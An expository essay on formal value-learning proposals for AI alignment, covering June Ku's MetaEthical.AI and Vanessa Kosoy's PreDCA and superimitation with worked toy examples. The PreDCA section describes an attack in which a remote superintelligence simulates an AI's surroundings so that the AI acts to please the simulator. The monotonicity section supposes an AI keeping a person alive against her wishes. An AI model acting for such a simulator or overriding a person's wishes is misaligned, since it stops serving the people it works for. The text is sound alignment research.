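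Ku assumes a computer without limits and a causal model that covers, in full physical detail, both the world and the brains of the adults who live in it. A causal model, in the sense of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, specifies how each variable depends on the others, so it also predicts what would happen if someone changed one of them. Ku imagines that an oracle supplies the model, though she thinks emulations of whole brains would probably be enough. The main function in her code takes the model of the world and a set of brain models and returns a utility function for an AI. In between are five steps:

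1. Find the decision algorithm that each brain implements.
2. Work out what the expressions in that algorithm refer to.
3. Use the brain's own standards for changing its values to define its rational values.
4. Since real brains are too messy for anyone to apply those standards directly, simulate many ways the person could develop and combine the results.
5. Restate each person's rational values in terms of the world, then combine people.

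The first two steps are extraction and the next two are idealisation. However, Ku fits every brain to the same general type of agent, which has beliefs, preferences, and preferences about how to value and decide.

### Choosing the decision algorithm

A decision algorithm, in Ku's sense, describes a brain by its degrees of belief and its preferences instead of its bare causal states. To count as implementing the algorithm, the brain has to match it step by step. Let δ be the rule that takes each brain state to the next one, d the corresponding rule for the algorithm, and f a function that translates brain states into states of the algorithm. Then, for every brain state b:

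f(δ(b)) = d(f(b)).

We get the same result whether we let the brain run and then translate, or translate first and then run the algorithm. Ku takes her account of implementation from Chalmers and considers the brain's responses to all possible inputs, to try to ensure that a rock doesn't count as implementing every program.

Many algorithms will still match a given brain. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* (Ku, 2019) gives four further criteria, and the brain's decision algorithm is the one that satisfies them best:

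- Compression: the algorithm gives a short description of how the brain's states follow one another.
- Coherence: its degrees of belief obey the laws of probability and fit the causal models that the brain itself represents.
- Instrumental rationality: it chooses well by its own preferences, including those about what to value.
- Ambition: it explains as much of the brain as possible.

Coherence and instrumental rationality make up what philosophers call charity, the policy of interpreting people as making sense where we can.

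Here is an invented brain that belongs to a very simple smoker. Two of its cells, A and B, can each hold any whole number from 0 to 10. When someone offers her a cigarette, she smokes it if A is higher than B and refuses it otherwise. A third cell, C, can hold −1, 0 or 1. In each quiet hour, A falls by 1 if C is 1, B falls by 1 if C is −1, and neither changes if C is 0. A and B never fall below 0. At the moment, A is 6, B is 4 and C is 1.

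The obvious interpretation is that A is the strength of her desire to smoke, B is the strength of her desire to be healthy, and C shows which of the two she would rather lose. We can check this against a quiet hour. If we let the brain run and then translate, A falls to 5, so her desires have strengths 5 and 4. If we translate first, we get desires of strengths 6 and 4 and a wish to lose the first. The algorithm then acts on that wish and reduces the first desire to 5, so both orders give the same result.

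There are at least three rival interpretations:

| Interpretation | What counts against it |
|---|---|
| She has no preferences, only a list of what to do in each of her 726 states | Compression |
| She dislikes smoking by 6 and refusing by 4, and always does what she dislikes more | Instrumental rationality |
| She wants to smoke and to be healthy, but the fall in A is mere wear, like the fading of a memory | Ambition |

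(The number of states is 11 × 11 × 3 × 2, since she may be facing either a cigarette or a quiet hour.)

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour and simplicity cannot rule out the interpretation that the smoker does whatever she dislikes more. Ku rules it out by assuming charity, which is the kind of normative assumption they had called for. It is less certain that Ku's criteria rule out the case of mere wear. That interpretation agrees with the obvious one about every number in the brain, and it may well have a shorter description because it has one fewer preference. Ku's criterion of ambition favours including the wish to lose the craving, but which algorithm does best overall depends on how much extra length a more ambitious explanation is worth.

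Charity and compression can also conflict when interpreting real people. Counting regret as part of the outcome makes the popular choices in Allais's problem rational, but it makes the utility function more complicated.

### Whether the structure is in the brain

One commenter doubted that preferences are in the brain. He proposed treating them as parts of our model of a human being, a story we use to predict what people do. Ku replied that a physical state is a real belief or desire when it plays the right role. To specify the roles, she combines Chalmers's account of implementation with Dennett's intentional stance.

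The commenter was not satisfied. He imagined Laplace's demon, a being that knows a brain's exact physical state and can calculate everything it will do. The demon could predict which button a person will press without using the idea of a want. He asked who an interpretation is better for, if Ku selects it because it explains the brain better. He would tell the demon to model him by his own standards for what counts as a belief or a desire.

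Ku's criteria provide part of an answer. How far an algorithm compresses the brain's transitions doesn't depend on what the observer already knows, so the demon could calculate the scores and would pick the same algorithm as anyone else who used the criteria. But the demon would have no reason to use Ku's criteria, or her way of balancing them, unless somebody told it to. Nesov had conceded that any method of extraction is a bet by its designers. Ku states her bet explicitly, so other researchers can examine and change it.

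### What the brain's expressions refer to

So far, the smoker's algorithm contains a preference of strength 6, but nothing specifies that the preference is about smoking. To assign meanings, Ku draws on a method of defining terms by their roles, which goes back to the philosophers Frank Ramsey and David Lewis.

Suppose a doctor believes that something in the well water causes fever and that boiling destroys it. She calls it "the agent", although she has no idea what it is. We can replace her new term with a variable and say that exactly one thing is in the water, causes fever and is destroyed by boiling. "The agent" then refers to whatever that thing is, perhaps a bacterium she has never heard of. The method can define several terms at once. If T is a theory with new terms t₁, …, tₙ and familiar terms o₁, …, oₘ, the new terms refer to the only things x₁, …, xₙ for which this is true:

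T(x₁, …, xₙ; o₁, …, oₘ).

The method needs some familiar terms to start from. In *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, Ku uses sense data, which refer to their own occurrence, and builds other meanings from logical and causal combinations of them. Suppose the smoker's brain has one cell that fires when she smells smoke and another that fires when she coughs. If an expression in her brain functions as "whatever causes this smell and that cough", it refers to tobacco smoke, provided that only tobacco smoke causes both.

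In a world where burning leaves caused the smell and the cough, the same expression would refer to the smoke from the leaves. An expression's intension is the rule that gives its referent in each possible world. Ku uses "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" to illustrate why meaning involves more than reference. The two phrases may apply to exactly the same animals, but they have different intensions because there could be an animal with only one of the organs.

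The commenter who brought up Laplace's demon also objected that we can't find out what a system wants by looking only inside it. A thermostat may contain a metal strip that bends with the temperature and works a switch, but we can't tell what the thermostat's goal is until we know whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner. He thought people were similar. If a newly created superintelligence first met a human with electrodes stimulating the brain's pleasure centres, it might conclude that humans value pleasant brain states. If it first met humans in their ancestral environment, it might conclude that they value nutritious food or healthy babies, even though the brains would be basically the same.

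In Ku's account, the simplest systems refer only to their own sensory states. A brain refers to something outside itself if attributing thoughts about the cause of its sensations explains its reasoning better than attributing thoughts about the sensations alone. Suppose a smoker dislikes smoke in her bedroom. Her preference may be about the smell if she is content to wear a nose clip, but it is probably about the smoke if she opens the window instead.

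This seems a good answer for the thermostat, since nothing in its workings requires thoughts about the room. It also allows two identical brains in different surroundings to have the same intensions but different referents. The remaining difficulty is what to do when nothing fits a term's role, as with the nurse who believes in souls. If "soul" functions in her brain as "whatever makes this face calm and this voice steady", it refers to a state of the patient's brain, and she has been caring about something real. But if the role also includes surviving death, nothing fits it exactly. Lewis allowed a term to refer to whatever comes nearest to fitting its role, if it comes near enough, but someone has to decide what counts as near enough. A reader of Ku's code similarly worried that the closest match might not be what people want to refer to.

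### Rational values from higher-order preferences

Ku defines a brain's rational utility function as the one its decision algorithm would arrive at if it made more optimal decisions while avoiding unrelated distortions of value. These decisions are about what to value or how to decide, and they are optimal if they maximise the brain's higher-order utility.

In the toy brain, cell C encodes the smoker's higher-order preference not to want to smoke, so the optimal decision in every quiet hour is to reduce A. After two hours A and B are both at 4, and she would refuse a cigarette. After six hours A is at 0, where it stays. Her rational values are therefore 0 for smoking and 4 for health, although her actual values favor smoking.

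If C were at −1, the same calculation would remove her concern for health and leave the craving at 6. Ku accepts such results. Her theory specifies how to identify a person's higher-order utility function, and she officially takes no position on what those functions contain. When another commenter asked whether utility consists of happiness, money or, on his own view, minimising prediction errors, Ku said that this also depends on the person's brain. Her unofficial guess was that people's higher-order preferences amount to some form of reflective equilibrium and favour bringing their values closer to it. Armstrong refuses to aim at reflective equilibrium because a person could reach it by giving up most of what she cares about. On Ku's theory, someone who shares his refusal has a higher-order preference against such losses, and the AI should respect it.

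One commenter thought that people's moral views depend heavily on the status games they play, and that many people may be in games that make them want to freeze their views and stop reflecting. He asked what the algorithm would do with these people. Ku agreed that people's moral views often fail to follow from their fundamental standards. She said that her theory follows only the paths on which they reason correctly from those standards, and that conscious desires count for little unless the standards endorse them.

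That works if the wish to stop reflecting is a surface opinion that a person's deeper standards would reject. But a member of a strict sect may hold it as one of her deepest standards, and only because of how the sect rewards its members. Ku's definition would then preserve the wish, because it is part of the member's present decision algorithm regardless of how she acquired it. Likewise, the miser remains a miser if his highest standards approve of hoarding.

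### Simulating how the person could develop

Ku first tried to extract a brain's higher-order criteria and apply them directly, as we just did with cell C. She came to think that brains are too messy for this. Her final version simulates all the possible continuations of a person, meaning the ways her life and thinking might go from here, and lets the resulting utility functions form a kind of parliament. The weight of each member depends on three things:

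- Optimality: how well the continuation's changes in value satisfy the person's higher-order preferences.
- Agential identity: how free the continuation is from changes in value that have other causes, which Ku calls distortions.
- Likelihood: how probable the continuation is.

Ku compares agential identity to personal identity. Agential identity is meant to ensure that the simulation reveals the person's own dispositions, not those "of a stranger or a funhouse mirror distortion".

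Let us apply this to the smoker. The figures below are invented, and so is the rule of multiplying the three factors.

| Continuation | Optimality | Agential identity | Likelihood | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She has a quiet week and her wish removes the craving | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 84% |
| She takes a job among smokers and the craving grows | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 13% |
| A head injury removes the craving | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3% |

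Her most likely future is the job among smokers, but it gets only 13% of the weight. The head injury ends her craving for cigarettes, as she wanted, but it still counts as a distortion because her wish to lose the craving had nothing to do with the change.

A commenter on *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* suspected that the idea of distortion assumed an answer to what people should value. He asked how anyone could tell a distortion from a rational value when one person's bias may be another's taste. He added that much of what makes people unique lies in their distortions, and that removing these might leave everyone with the same norm.

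Ku replied that a distortion is any change in value that does not come from satisfying higher-order decision criteria. The specification does not list noise, biases and mere associations; she had mentioned them as things she expected the definition to cover. A higher-order criterion never counts as a distortion, even if the person eventually rejects it, because a rejected criterion is more like a reason that other reasons have outweighed. On uniqueness, she mostly does not believe in norms that apply to all agents. She expects humans to overlap a good deal because of their shared evolution, with some differences from development and environment. Even a norm that everyone shares could preserve differences between people if it takes each person's current state into account.

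Ku's account of rationality therefore doesn't assume a list of approved values, but its definition of distortion relies on the decision algorithm from the first step to distinguish decisions from everything else that happens in a brain. If the fall in the smoker's A is a decision, the quiet week has full agential identity and her rational self gives up smoking. If the fall is only wear, the quiet week is a distortion like the head injury, and nothing in her decision algorithm counts against keeping the craving at 6. The smoker and her cells are the same in both cases, so her rational values depend on how much the analyst valued ambition over brevity when choosing between two descriptions of her.

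The construction also has to specify how the three weights trade off against each other. Thinking for a century may satisfy someone's higher-order preferences much better than thinking for a week, but it also gives unrelated influences more time to act on her. How long her ideal self gets to think therefore depends on how much loss of agential identity a gain in optimality can outweigh.

### The comparison with Christiano's proposal

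One commenter preferred Paul Christiano's 2012 definition because it assumes less about the nature of ethics. In that definition, a simulated person deliberates for as long as she likes and then writes down a utility function. Ku thought status games and other biases were a much bigger problem for Christiano's approach than for hers, because it simulates the whole person, biases included. The simulated person might grow wiser, but she might also keep her moral blind spots, go subtly mad in such strange circumstances, or gradually become someone whose values no longer reflect the original's. Ku preferred to understand moral reasoning precisely and extrapolate only that. She would not trust any human's morality with so much at stake, since even the most virtuous people in history had serious moral flaws.

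Ku's criticism of Christiano is fair, but her own final version also simulates whole people. As she acknowledged to the commenter who asked about distortion, the simulation has to place a brain in particular circumstances, which bring their own influences. The difference is that she gives a continuation less weight the more these influences distort it, while Christiano relies on the person to notice and correct the distortion. To calculate that weight, Ku has to separate values from errors inside the brain, which Christiano never has to do.

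Ku was sympathetic to the worry that an AI with a mistaken theory of ethics built in would be fragile. As one safeguard, she suggested using her theory of meaning to check whether our concept of "ought" matches the AI's theory of ethics. Ideally, the AI would start with a theory good enough to revise itself into the correct one. She also wanted the AI to show its work and to solve unrelated philosophical problems, so that people could judge its reasoning. These checks would help with errors in the ethical theory, but the first assumes that the theory of meaning is right.

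### Restating values and combining people

At this point each person's rational utility function still uses the expressions in her own brain. The smoker has a preference about whatever causes a certain smell and a certain cough, and her neighbour may have one about the stuff in the red packet. Ku replaces these expressions with what they refer to, so both preferences are then about tobacco. She calls the results extensional utility functions, which let us compare what different people want.

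A social welfare function then combines people's utility functions by choosing what Ku describes as something like a centre of gravity between them. The inputs are individual adult brains, so children and animals matter only as far as adults' rational values include them. Porter had hoped that a villain's trillion copies would not affect CEV, because it would work from the architecture that all humans share. Ku's construction combines individuals, so she would need a further rule to stop the copies from outweighing everyone else.

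In the first version, the utility functions are ordinal, meaning they rank outcomes but don't measure how much better one is than another. One commenter pointed out that the AI then can't choose between the middle of three outcomes and a lottery with a 50% chance each of the best and the worst. For example, two people who both prefer coffee to tea and tea to water may choose differently between tea and a coin flip for coffee or water. Ku called this a "nice catch" and said she would probably have to make the functions rank lotteries instead of outcomes.

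That would be enough for one person whose ranking satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, because their theorem then guarantees a utility function that represents the ranking. It isn't enough for a group, because a compromise between rankings that each satisfy the axioms may violate independence, and then no utility function represents it. There are also infinitely many lotteries, which rules out simple ways of measuring how far apart two people's rankings are.

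The commenter had a second objection, that the compromise depends on which outcomes we treat as the same. Suppose a town of 13 people has to choose between a clinic, a park and a road:

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Clinic | Park | Road |
| 4 | Park | Road | Clinic |
| 4 | Road | Clinic | Park |

A simple version of a centre of gravity is the ranking with the smallest total distance from everyone's, where the distance between two rankings is the number of pairs they put in opposite orders. Here that ranking is clinic, park, road, with a total of 16. The next closest rankings have totals of 18.

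Suppose the builders could finish the road on a Monday or a Tuesday, and nobody minds which. If we list these as two outcomes, every disagreement about the road counts twice. The total for clinic, park, road rises to 28, but the total for park, road, clinic rises only to 27. The town should now build the park, because we have drawn a distinction that nobody there cares about.

Ku replied that this initial version assumes an ontology, which might come from an oracle or from the world model that the AI has inferred. Other social welfare functions may be less sensitive to how the ontology divides up outcomes. But if the compromise does vary with the ontology, people's brains alone do not determine what the AI should do. The problem may also arise for a single person, because Ku uses a social welfare function to combine that person's continuations. The way we divide up outcomes could therefore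 affect that person's rational values.

The commenter with the demon suggested that the AI infer people's values from all kinds of data about them while working out where those values belong in its world model, rather than fixing the model first. Ku did not object to this as a practical method. She thought a scaled-down version of her AI would rely on heuristics and indirect evidence anyway, but would need an accurate concept of what it was trying to approximate. Her specification is meant to provide that concept, but it assumes an ontology and gives no instructions for choosing one.

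### Attempts to assess the work

Mitchell Porter called MetaEthical.AI the most sophisticated sketch he had seen of how to make a human-friendly AI. He counted Ku's work as one of three milestones in the subject's history, along with Yudkowsky's CEV in 2004 and Christiano's 2016 plan for keeping an AI aligned while amplifying its capabilities. He thought her scheme could conceivably be enough to solve the problem, and was confident that someone could build a limited version that used heuristic models in place of the complete ones.

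Few other people seem to have felt able to judge. Ku wrote the code in setlX, a little-known programming language based on set theory, and apologised for not having "at least written it in English". She chose it because she could program more fluently than she could write mathematics, and because a compiler would catch some of her mistakes. One early reader liked the intention but said he did not understand the project specifically enough to evaluate it. Another spent about an hour on it, struggled to understand it, and asked whether anyone had reviewed it. The person who answered said the questions were outside his expertise. A third had looked at the website without reaching a view, but when Porter praised the project, he said he would consider donating because he valued Porter's opinion highly.

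In late 2019, Ku wrote an outline of about 4,800 words that was much easier to read than the code, and took questions on it from a working group on AI and philosophy at the University of California, Berkeley. She gave a 25-minute talk about the ideas behind the project in 2021, with questions from Stuart Armstrong and the AI Safety Reading Group. In July 2026, her forum profile showed no later version.

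One reader of the original announcement expected the code to contain functions that nobody knows how to compute, such as the one that maps each brain to its rational self's values. He asked how many scientific breakthroughs it would take to learn how, though he thought even a schema for friendly AI had great value. Ku asked him to name a specific function of this kind. The only one she knew of was Kolmogorov complexity, and she thought a finite approximation could replace it. She said the rest should be computable in principle, though the time required might be "super-duper exponentially exponential".

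Ku had written automated tests for about 42% of the procedures, mostly the easier ones in simple cases, because code for an infinitely powerful computer is hard to test on an ordinary one. She expected the remaining bugs to be fairly minor. Tests can show only that a procedure does what she intended, not that her criteria pick out what a person really values. She thought of the code as a scaffold in which someone who disagreed with one of her philosophical theories could replace that theory and keep the rest.

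## Vanessa Kosoy's construction: from a universe to a user's utility function

Ku assumed a model of the world with the brains already marked out, whereas Vanessa Kosoy wanted an AI that could find the people itself. It would start only from its own hypotheses about the universe and work out which programs the universe runs, which of those are agents, which agent is its user, and what that user wants. It would then pursue the user's utility function with more computing power than the user has.

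Vanessa Kosoy was a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and had worked in software engineering for over 15 years (Filan, 2022, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*). In the discussion of the Zerg, she had expected somebody to find a rigorous definition of an agent's values, and the construction in this section is her own attempt at one.

### Which programs a universe runs

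Kosoy and Appel (2021) begin *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* by criticizing AIXI, whose hypotheses predict its own observations. A physical theory can only make such predictions with added "bridge rules", which specify where the agent is and how the state of the particles determines the pixels in its camera. Defining hypotheses over observations makes some absurd ones too plausible. For example, "all the pixels go black" is easy to state, so AIXI would take seriously the possibility that physics changes whenever a towel covers its camera.

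The alternative is a single hypothesis about both physical states and the outputs of programs. The agent doesn't know every program's output, but it has beliefs about how the physical world would differ if an output were different. The universe runs a program to the extent that the physical state depends on that program's output.

Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and a lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and 0.2 if it is 0. The two distributions overlap by 0.2 for "on" and 0.1 for "off", or 0.3 in total. This 0.3 of the probability is the same whatever the program outputs, so the universe runs the program with probability at least 0.7. Kosoy and Appel call the general version of this calculation the bridge transform.

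On this criterion, Putnam's rock does not run the parcel program, because it would warm in the sun the same way whichever road the program chose. But the bridge transform gives only a lower bound, because a closer look at the lamp might reveal small details that depend on other programs. The agent can therefore never be sure that a program isn't running.

The agent also can't use ordinary probabilities to represent its uncertainty about outputs. Kosoy explained that if it did, the transform would imply that more or less every program is always running, much as one might say that every universe runs "2 + 2". Infra-Bayesianism, which she and Appel had already developed, instead lets an agent hold a set of probability distributions and judge each policy by whichever one is worst for it. They had wanted this because an agent can't contain a complete description of a universe that it is part of.

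### Why utilities range over computations

Different hypotheses may describe physics in terms of particles, fields or something nobody has thought of, so an agent whose utilities were about physical states would face de Blanc's ontological crisis. A translation attached to each hypothesis could identify which of its states contain paperclips, but it would be another bridge rule with the same faults. For example, a rule that a constant of physics doubles if all the paperclips are red would add little complexity.

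Kosoy and Appel instead define value in terms of the computations that physical processes carry out. Every hypothesis covers the same programs, so the utility function never needs translating from one hypothesis to another. If an agent cares about its own experiences, the relevant computation is its own code running on those experiences. If it wants diamonds, its designers choose a theory of physics in which they can define "diamond" and write a program that simulates that theory. A history full of diamonds is real if the universe runs the part of the simulation that contains it.

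Kosoy and Appel could define diamonds by their chemistry or by quantum mechanics, and the two definitions might apply to different things in other universes. They regard the choice as a matter of definition. They think human values are a similar case, since most of what people value could be stated in terms of a "theory of people" implicit in the brain.

This works well for the nurse who cares about contented patients, provided her theory of people describes them accurately enough. It helps less with souls, because if her theory of souls is a program that no universe runs, her utility function is well defined but gives her no reason to prefer one act to another.

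### Measuring how well an agent serves a goal

Once the AI knows which programs are running, it has to decide which are agents and what they want. Take a utility function U and a program's policy, and draw other policies at random from some baseline. The policy's score for U is:

score = −log₂(share of baseline policies that do at least as well by U).

If one policy in 1,024 does at least as well, the score is 10 bits. If half of them do, it is 1 bit.

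In the simplest version of the inference, one subtracts K(U), the length in bits of the shortest program that computes U. A utility function's probability is then proportional to 2 raised to the power of the result. Here are some invented figures for the parcel program, supposing that its policy takes 20 bits to describe:

| Utility function | Share that do at least as well | Score | K(U) | Result |
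|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver parcels on time and intact | 1 in 1,024 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Keep off the motorway | 1 in 32 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Make exactly the choices the program makes | 1 in 1,048,576 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Delay and lose parcels | Nearly all | 0 | 6 | −6 |

Delivering parcels beats keeping off the motorway by 2⁴ to 2², or 4 to 1. It beats its own opposite by 1,024 to 1.

The trivial utility function, in the third row, loses because describing it requires describing the whole policy, which takes as many bits as the perfect score adds. This depends on the baseline. Kosoy and Appel suggest one that favours simple policies, in which a policy that takes 20 bits to describe has a share of at least about 1 in 2²⁰, so the score for copying it exactly can't be much above 20. One reader pointed out that if the baseline treated all sequences of acts equally, only one sequence in 2¹⁰⁰ would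 match the program's over 100 mornings with two roads, and the trivial function would get 100 − 20 = 80.

The real goal can outscore the trivial one only if the agent is good at pursuing it. If one baseline policy in eight did as well as the parcel program, delivering parcels would score 3 − 6 = −3, below the trivial function's 0. A goal that takes 6 bits to describe can score above 0 only if fewer than one baseline policy in 64 achieves it as well as the agent does.

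Vanessa Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, presents this as an answer to Armstrong and Mindermann, but it relies on an assumption of the kind they asked for, that agents are good at getting what they want. The chess player who picks the losing move in 80 of 100 puzzles shows the drawback of this assumption. If the baseline is players who toss a coin for each move, only about one in 1.8 billion loses at least as often as she does, so her score for losing is about 31 bits. Nearly all of them win at least as often as she does, so her score for winning is about 0. Under this method, she therefore counts as skilled at losing.

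A defender could say that the puzzles are too small a sample, because the user's policy covers everything she would do in any situation, including whether she would hire a coach. Kosoy also wants the policy to include some of what happens inside the user's head. In her model, certain agents have an internal interface, through which they run computations and observe the results, and Kosoy suspects that parts of a human's inner life would count as inputs and outputs of such an interface. If the player spends her evenings looking for winning moves, her thoughts may provide evidence, missing from her moves, that she wants to win.

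Kosoy's 2023 version uses the length of the shortest policy that does at least as well as the agent's, instead of the share of policies that do. It also searches for the agent's beliefs along with its utility function, and penalizes the complexity of both. She did not know whether the old and new versions always give nearly the same result.

A reader pointed out that the new version may give a superb optimiser a low score, because a program that searches through every possible plan can be very short and perform just as well. Kosoy agreed that this was important and said she expected the version without computing limits to be only a toy model. A realistic version would have to count a program's running time as well as its length.

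### PreDCA

Kosoy combined these pieces in 2022 in a protocol named PreDCA, for "precursor detection, classification and assistance". For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI would do the following:

1. Find its precursors. An agent is a precursor of the AI if it could have acted in a way that prevented the AI's code from ever running.
2. Classify them as benign, malign or irrelevant, using their scores, their computing resources and perhaps a rough model of the human brain. Humans should count as benign, and animals and earlier AIs as irrelevant.
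3. Discard the hypothesis if any precursor is malign.
4. Infer the utility functions of the human precursors and combine them.

The AI then combines the results from the remaining hypotheses, perhaps by a vote on what to do, with each hypothesis weighted by its prior probability.

The classification guards against an attack in which a superintelligence elsewhere runs many simulations of the AI's surroundings, so that the AI concludes it is probably in a simulation and acts to please whoever controls it. Under this hypothesis, the simulator is a precursor because it could have chosen not to run the simulation. If the classifier recognises that the simulator is not a human, an animal or an earlier AI, the AI discards the hypothesis.

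PreDCA gives the AI no reason to change its users so that they are easier to satisfy. Its precursors are the people as they were before it changed them, so it acts on the utility functions they had then.

Kosoy noticed a gap in the definition of a precursor. If a hypothesis implies that a certain engineer was bound to build the AI, then supposing that she didn't build it contradicts the hypothesis, and the calculation has no answer. Kosoy suggested also considering vaguer versions of the hypothesis that leave the engineer's choice open. She had no concrete plan for the classifier, which would need knowledge from outside computer science.

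### Physicalist Superimitation

By 2023 Kosoy had turned PreDCA into Physicalist Superimitation, which she later renamed Computational Superimitation. Superimitating someone means pursuing their goals significantly better than they do. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning is usually meant only to match the person it learns from, or to remove the noise from their behaviour.

The new protocol looks for one user instead of all human precursors. The AI identifies her as the agent in the tightest causal loop with it at the start of its existence. For example, if the AI starts up in a room with her, she can read everything it prints and it watches her through a camera, so each quickly affects what the other observes. The AI considers her only up to the point where it begins to influence her. Since it has identified her as a program, it can still evaluate what that program would do in situations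 she never encountered. Kosoy left the extension to groups "as an exercise to the reader".

Kosoy also hoped to do without a separate classifier for malign simulators. Her argument rests on a conjecture that two physicalist agents with similar priors and mostly shared evidence will come to similar beliefs. To fool the AI, a simulator must also simulate the user the AI is interacting with. If the user also reasons as a physicalist, she should think it just as likely as the AI does that they are in a simulation, so the AI will not adopt beliefs the user would reject. Kosoy admitted that a crude simulation of the user might be enough to fool the AI, and that it is unclear whether humans reason as physicalists at all.

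In superimitation, the AI can infer the user's utility function precisely only if she is extremely good at pursuing it, which leaves the AI nothing to improve. If she is less competent, errors in the inference may cancel the benefit of better planning. Kosoy's solution is to give the AI another kind of advantage, such as more ways to act and observe or, preferably, hardware that can run computations the user can't. The user may then be pursuing her goal nearly as well as her brain allows, while the AI pursues the same goal much more effectively.

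This makes the idealisation step fairly conservative. Kosoy counts the AI as successful if it maximises the user's utility function according to the user's own beliefs. The AI may gather more evidence than the user has, but it should start from the user's prior and keep the user's goals.

Even so, the user may have no ideal successor. Kosoy and Appel found no obvious way to define a perfect physicalist agent. What an agent's policy achieves depends partly on the agent's own code, so a perfect agent would need the best possible policy for the code that produces it. They could not show that such an agent exists, but they expected to be able to prove that agents can have any finite score, however high. If they are right, the theory could rank possible successors without there being a best one.

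Superimitation was still an informal sketch in 2023, and Kosoy wrote that most of the work lay ahead. A commenter later worried that she and Appel might decide on their own that they had solved the problem and build a superintelligence. Kosoy replied that she did hope to build one on this basis, but only once the theory was much more developed and its assumptions had been extensively validated.

### The monotonicity requirement

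Kosoy thought the strongest objection to the 2021 theory was that it rules out some ordinary human preferences, because its agents can never prefer that the universe run fewer computations.

To see why, suppose an agent hates a computation that simulates torture. The bridge transform never rules out that a given program is running, and the agent judges its policies by the worst case. It therefore acts as if the torture is happening whatever it does, so only its preferences for more computation, and not its hatred of the torture, can affect its choices.

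Kosoy gave the example of an agent that cares only about experiencing a red room and experiencing a green one. It may prefer either colour, but it must rank having both experiences at least as high as having one, and having one at least as high as having neither. An agent that cares only about itself must therefore regard death as the worst outcome and can never object to extra copies of itself. One that cares about the world must regard the end of everything as the worst outcome. Many people think some lives are worse than death, so the theory could not represent or infer their values.

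Kosoy and Appel listed four possible responses, from the most plausible to the least:

- Humans are not perfect physicalists, so the theory needs a separate account of agents like us.
- The formalism is wrong. A cheap repair was available, but it spoiled the way beliefs should change when an agent moves to a more detailed picture of physics.
- Nobody can be certain that death is the end. Someone who prefers death to torture may really be giving some probability to a better afterlife.
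- We should accept the consequences and change our preferences.

The third response keeps the theory by reinterpreting what people believe. Under this response, someone who is sure there is no afterlife and still prefers death to torture would have to be wrong about her own beliefs. An AI that accepted this account might keep her alive against her wishes.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) takes the second route and gives new definitions that remove the requirement. In a note added to her 2023 article, Kosoy called the solution "seemingly satisfactory". If it is correct, the objection no longer applies, though anyone relying on the older definitions has to check what else changes.

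### Users who do not maximise anything

Kosoy has several answers to people who say humans have no utility function. She suspects much of the research on human irrationality would not replicate. She also points out that we recognise irrational behaviour as irrational, and often change it once we learn about it, which suggests that it reflects our limits rather than our preferences.

That is a good account of a shopper who stops letting an irrelevant number raise the price they'll pay, but it doesn't cover the woman who can't rank political freedom against material security. She may know all about utility theory and still see no mistake to correct.

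More generally, Kosoy argues that anyone who asks whether an AI is good for us already assumes that we have values for it to serve. Treating people as agents with utility functions is an approximation, as is talking about the Sun's centre of mass. Astronomers use that concept without trouble, even though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the Sun.

The astronomers have no trouble because every sensible way of counting the particles puts the centre in nearly the same place. Whether the same is true of people is disputed. For the woman deciding whether to emigrate, different weights on her two concerns fit her preferences equally well but imply that she should live in different countries. Kosoy thought the ambiguity in an imperfect agent's utility function could probably be resolved arbitrarily, or by choosing cautiously. This may be acceptable when little depends on the choice,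 but it gives up the claim that a description of the user determines what her successor should do.

Someone's brain may also contain several agents, as in Wei Dai's model of a master and a slave. Kosoy is willing to extend the theory if necessary, but thinks the agents might cooperate so well that they behave as one. She starts with the simplest model and looks for where it fails. This is a sensible way to do research, though it leaves open whether the finished theory will apply to humans.

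### Dependence on the prior

The length of a utility function depends on the programming language. In the table, delivering parcels scores only 2 bits higher than keeping off the motorway. If another language needed 3 more bits to describe the first goal and the same number for the second, the results would be 1 and 2, and the AI would infer that the program's goal is to keep off the motorway.

Kosoy doesn't expect stability for every system, and agrees that a rock has no canonical utility function. She hopes that the choice of language matters less as agents become more competent. In 2023 she conjectured that if one policy is perfect for two utility functions, the two must be the same up to rescaling, at least in the neighbourhood of each possible history. A reader asked about changing the utilities only in situations the agent never reaches. Kosoy conceded that this refutes the conjecture,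 because if the agent never performs an act, one can set the utility of everything that follows that act to 0. She suggested ways to repair the conjecture.

The gap may affect the user's successor, because an AI with more options than she has could reach situations about which her behaviour reveals nothing. The gap doesn't affect predictions of what she will do.

Inferring beliefs and utilities together creates another ambiguity. Suppose a woman carries an umbrella, a nuisance that lowers her utility by 3. She may think there is a 40% chance of rain and that getting wet would lower her utility by 10, or that there is a 20% chance and getting wet would lower it by 20. Either way, leaving the umbrella at home would lower her expected utility by 4, so her choice to carry it doesn't reveal which is true. Kosoy notes that one can probably recover only the product of probability and utility.

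This is harmless if the AI adopts the user's beliefs as well as her utilities. But if its designers give it its own prior, and it puts the probability of rain at 25%, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected loss of 2.5 on the first interpretation and 5 on the second, so the AI should leave it under the first and take it under the second.

Kosoy hoped that the AI's prior and the user's would differ no more than two reasonable programming languages do. Where the AI can learn from its mistakes, evidence would eventually outweigh the difference. She acknowledged that the difference matters when a mistake is irreversible, though "perhaps not critically". She also acknowledged that the protocol might have to rely more heavily on the prior it infers from the user.

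### Little room for a change of ends

Kosoy's superimitation has no separate step in which the user's values develop. It infers the ends that best explain what the user would already do, whereas Ku's construction derives new ends from a person's higher-order preferences. Under superimitation, the miser's successor is therefore likely to remain a miser, but with more money.

Reflection can still affect the inferred utility function, because the user's policy includes how she would act after years of thought. Suppose the smoker eventually quits in most possible futures and is glad of it. A utility function that favours health may then explain her whole policy better than one that favours smoking, and the AI would treat her present habit as a mistake about how to get what she wants. This fits Kosoy's view that people show which of their behaviours are irrational by changing them once they understand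 them.

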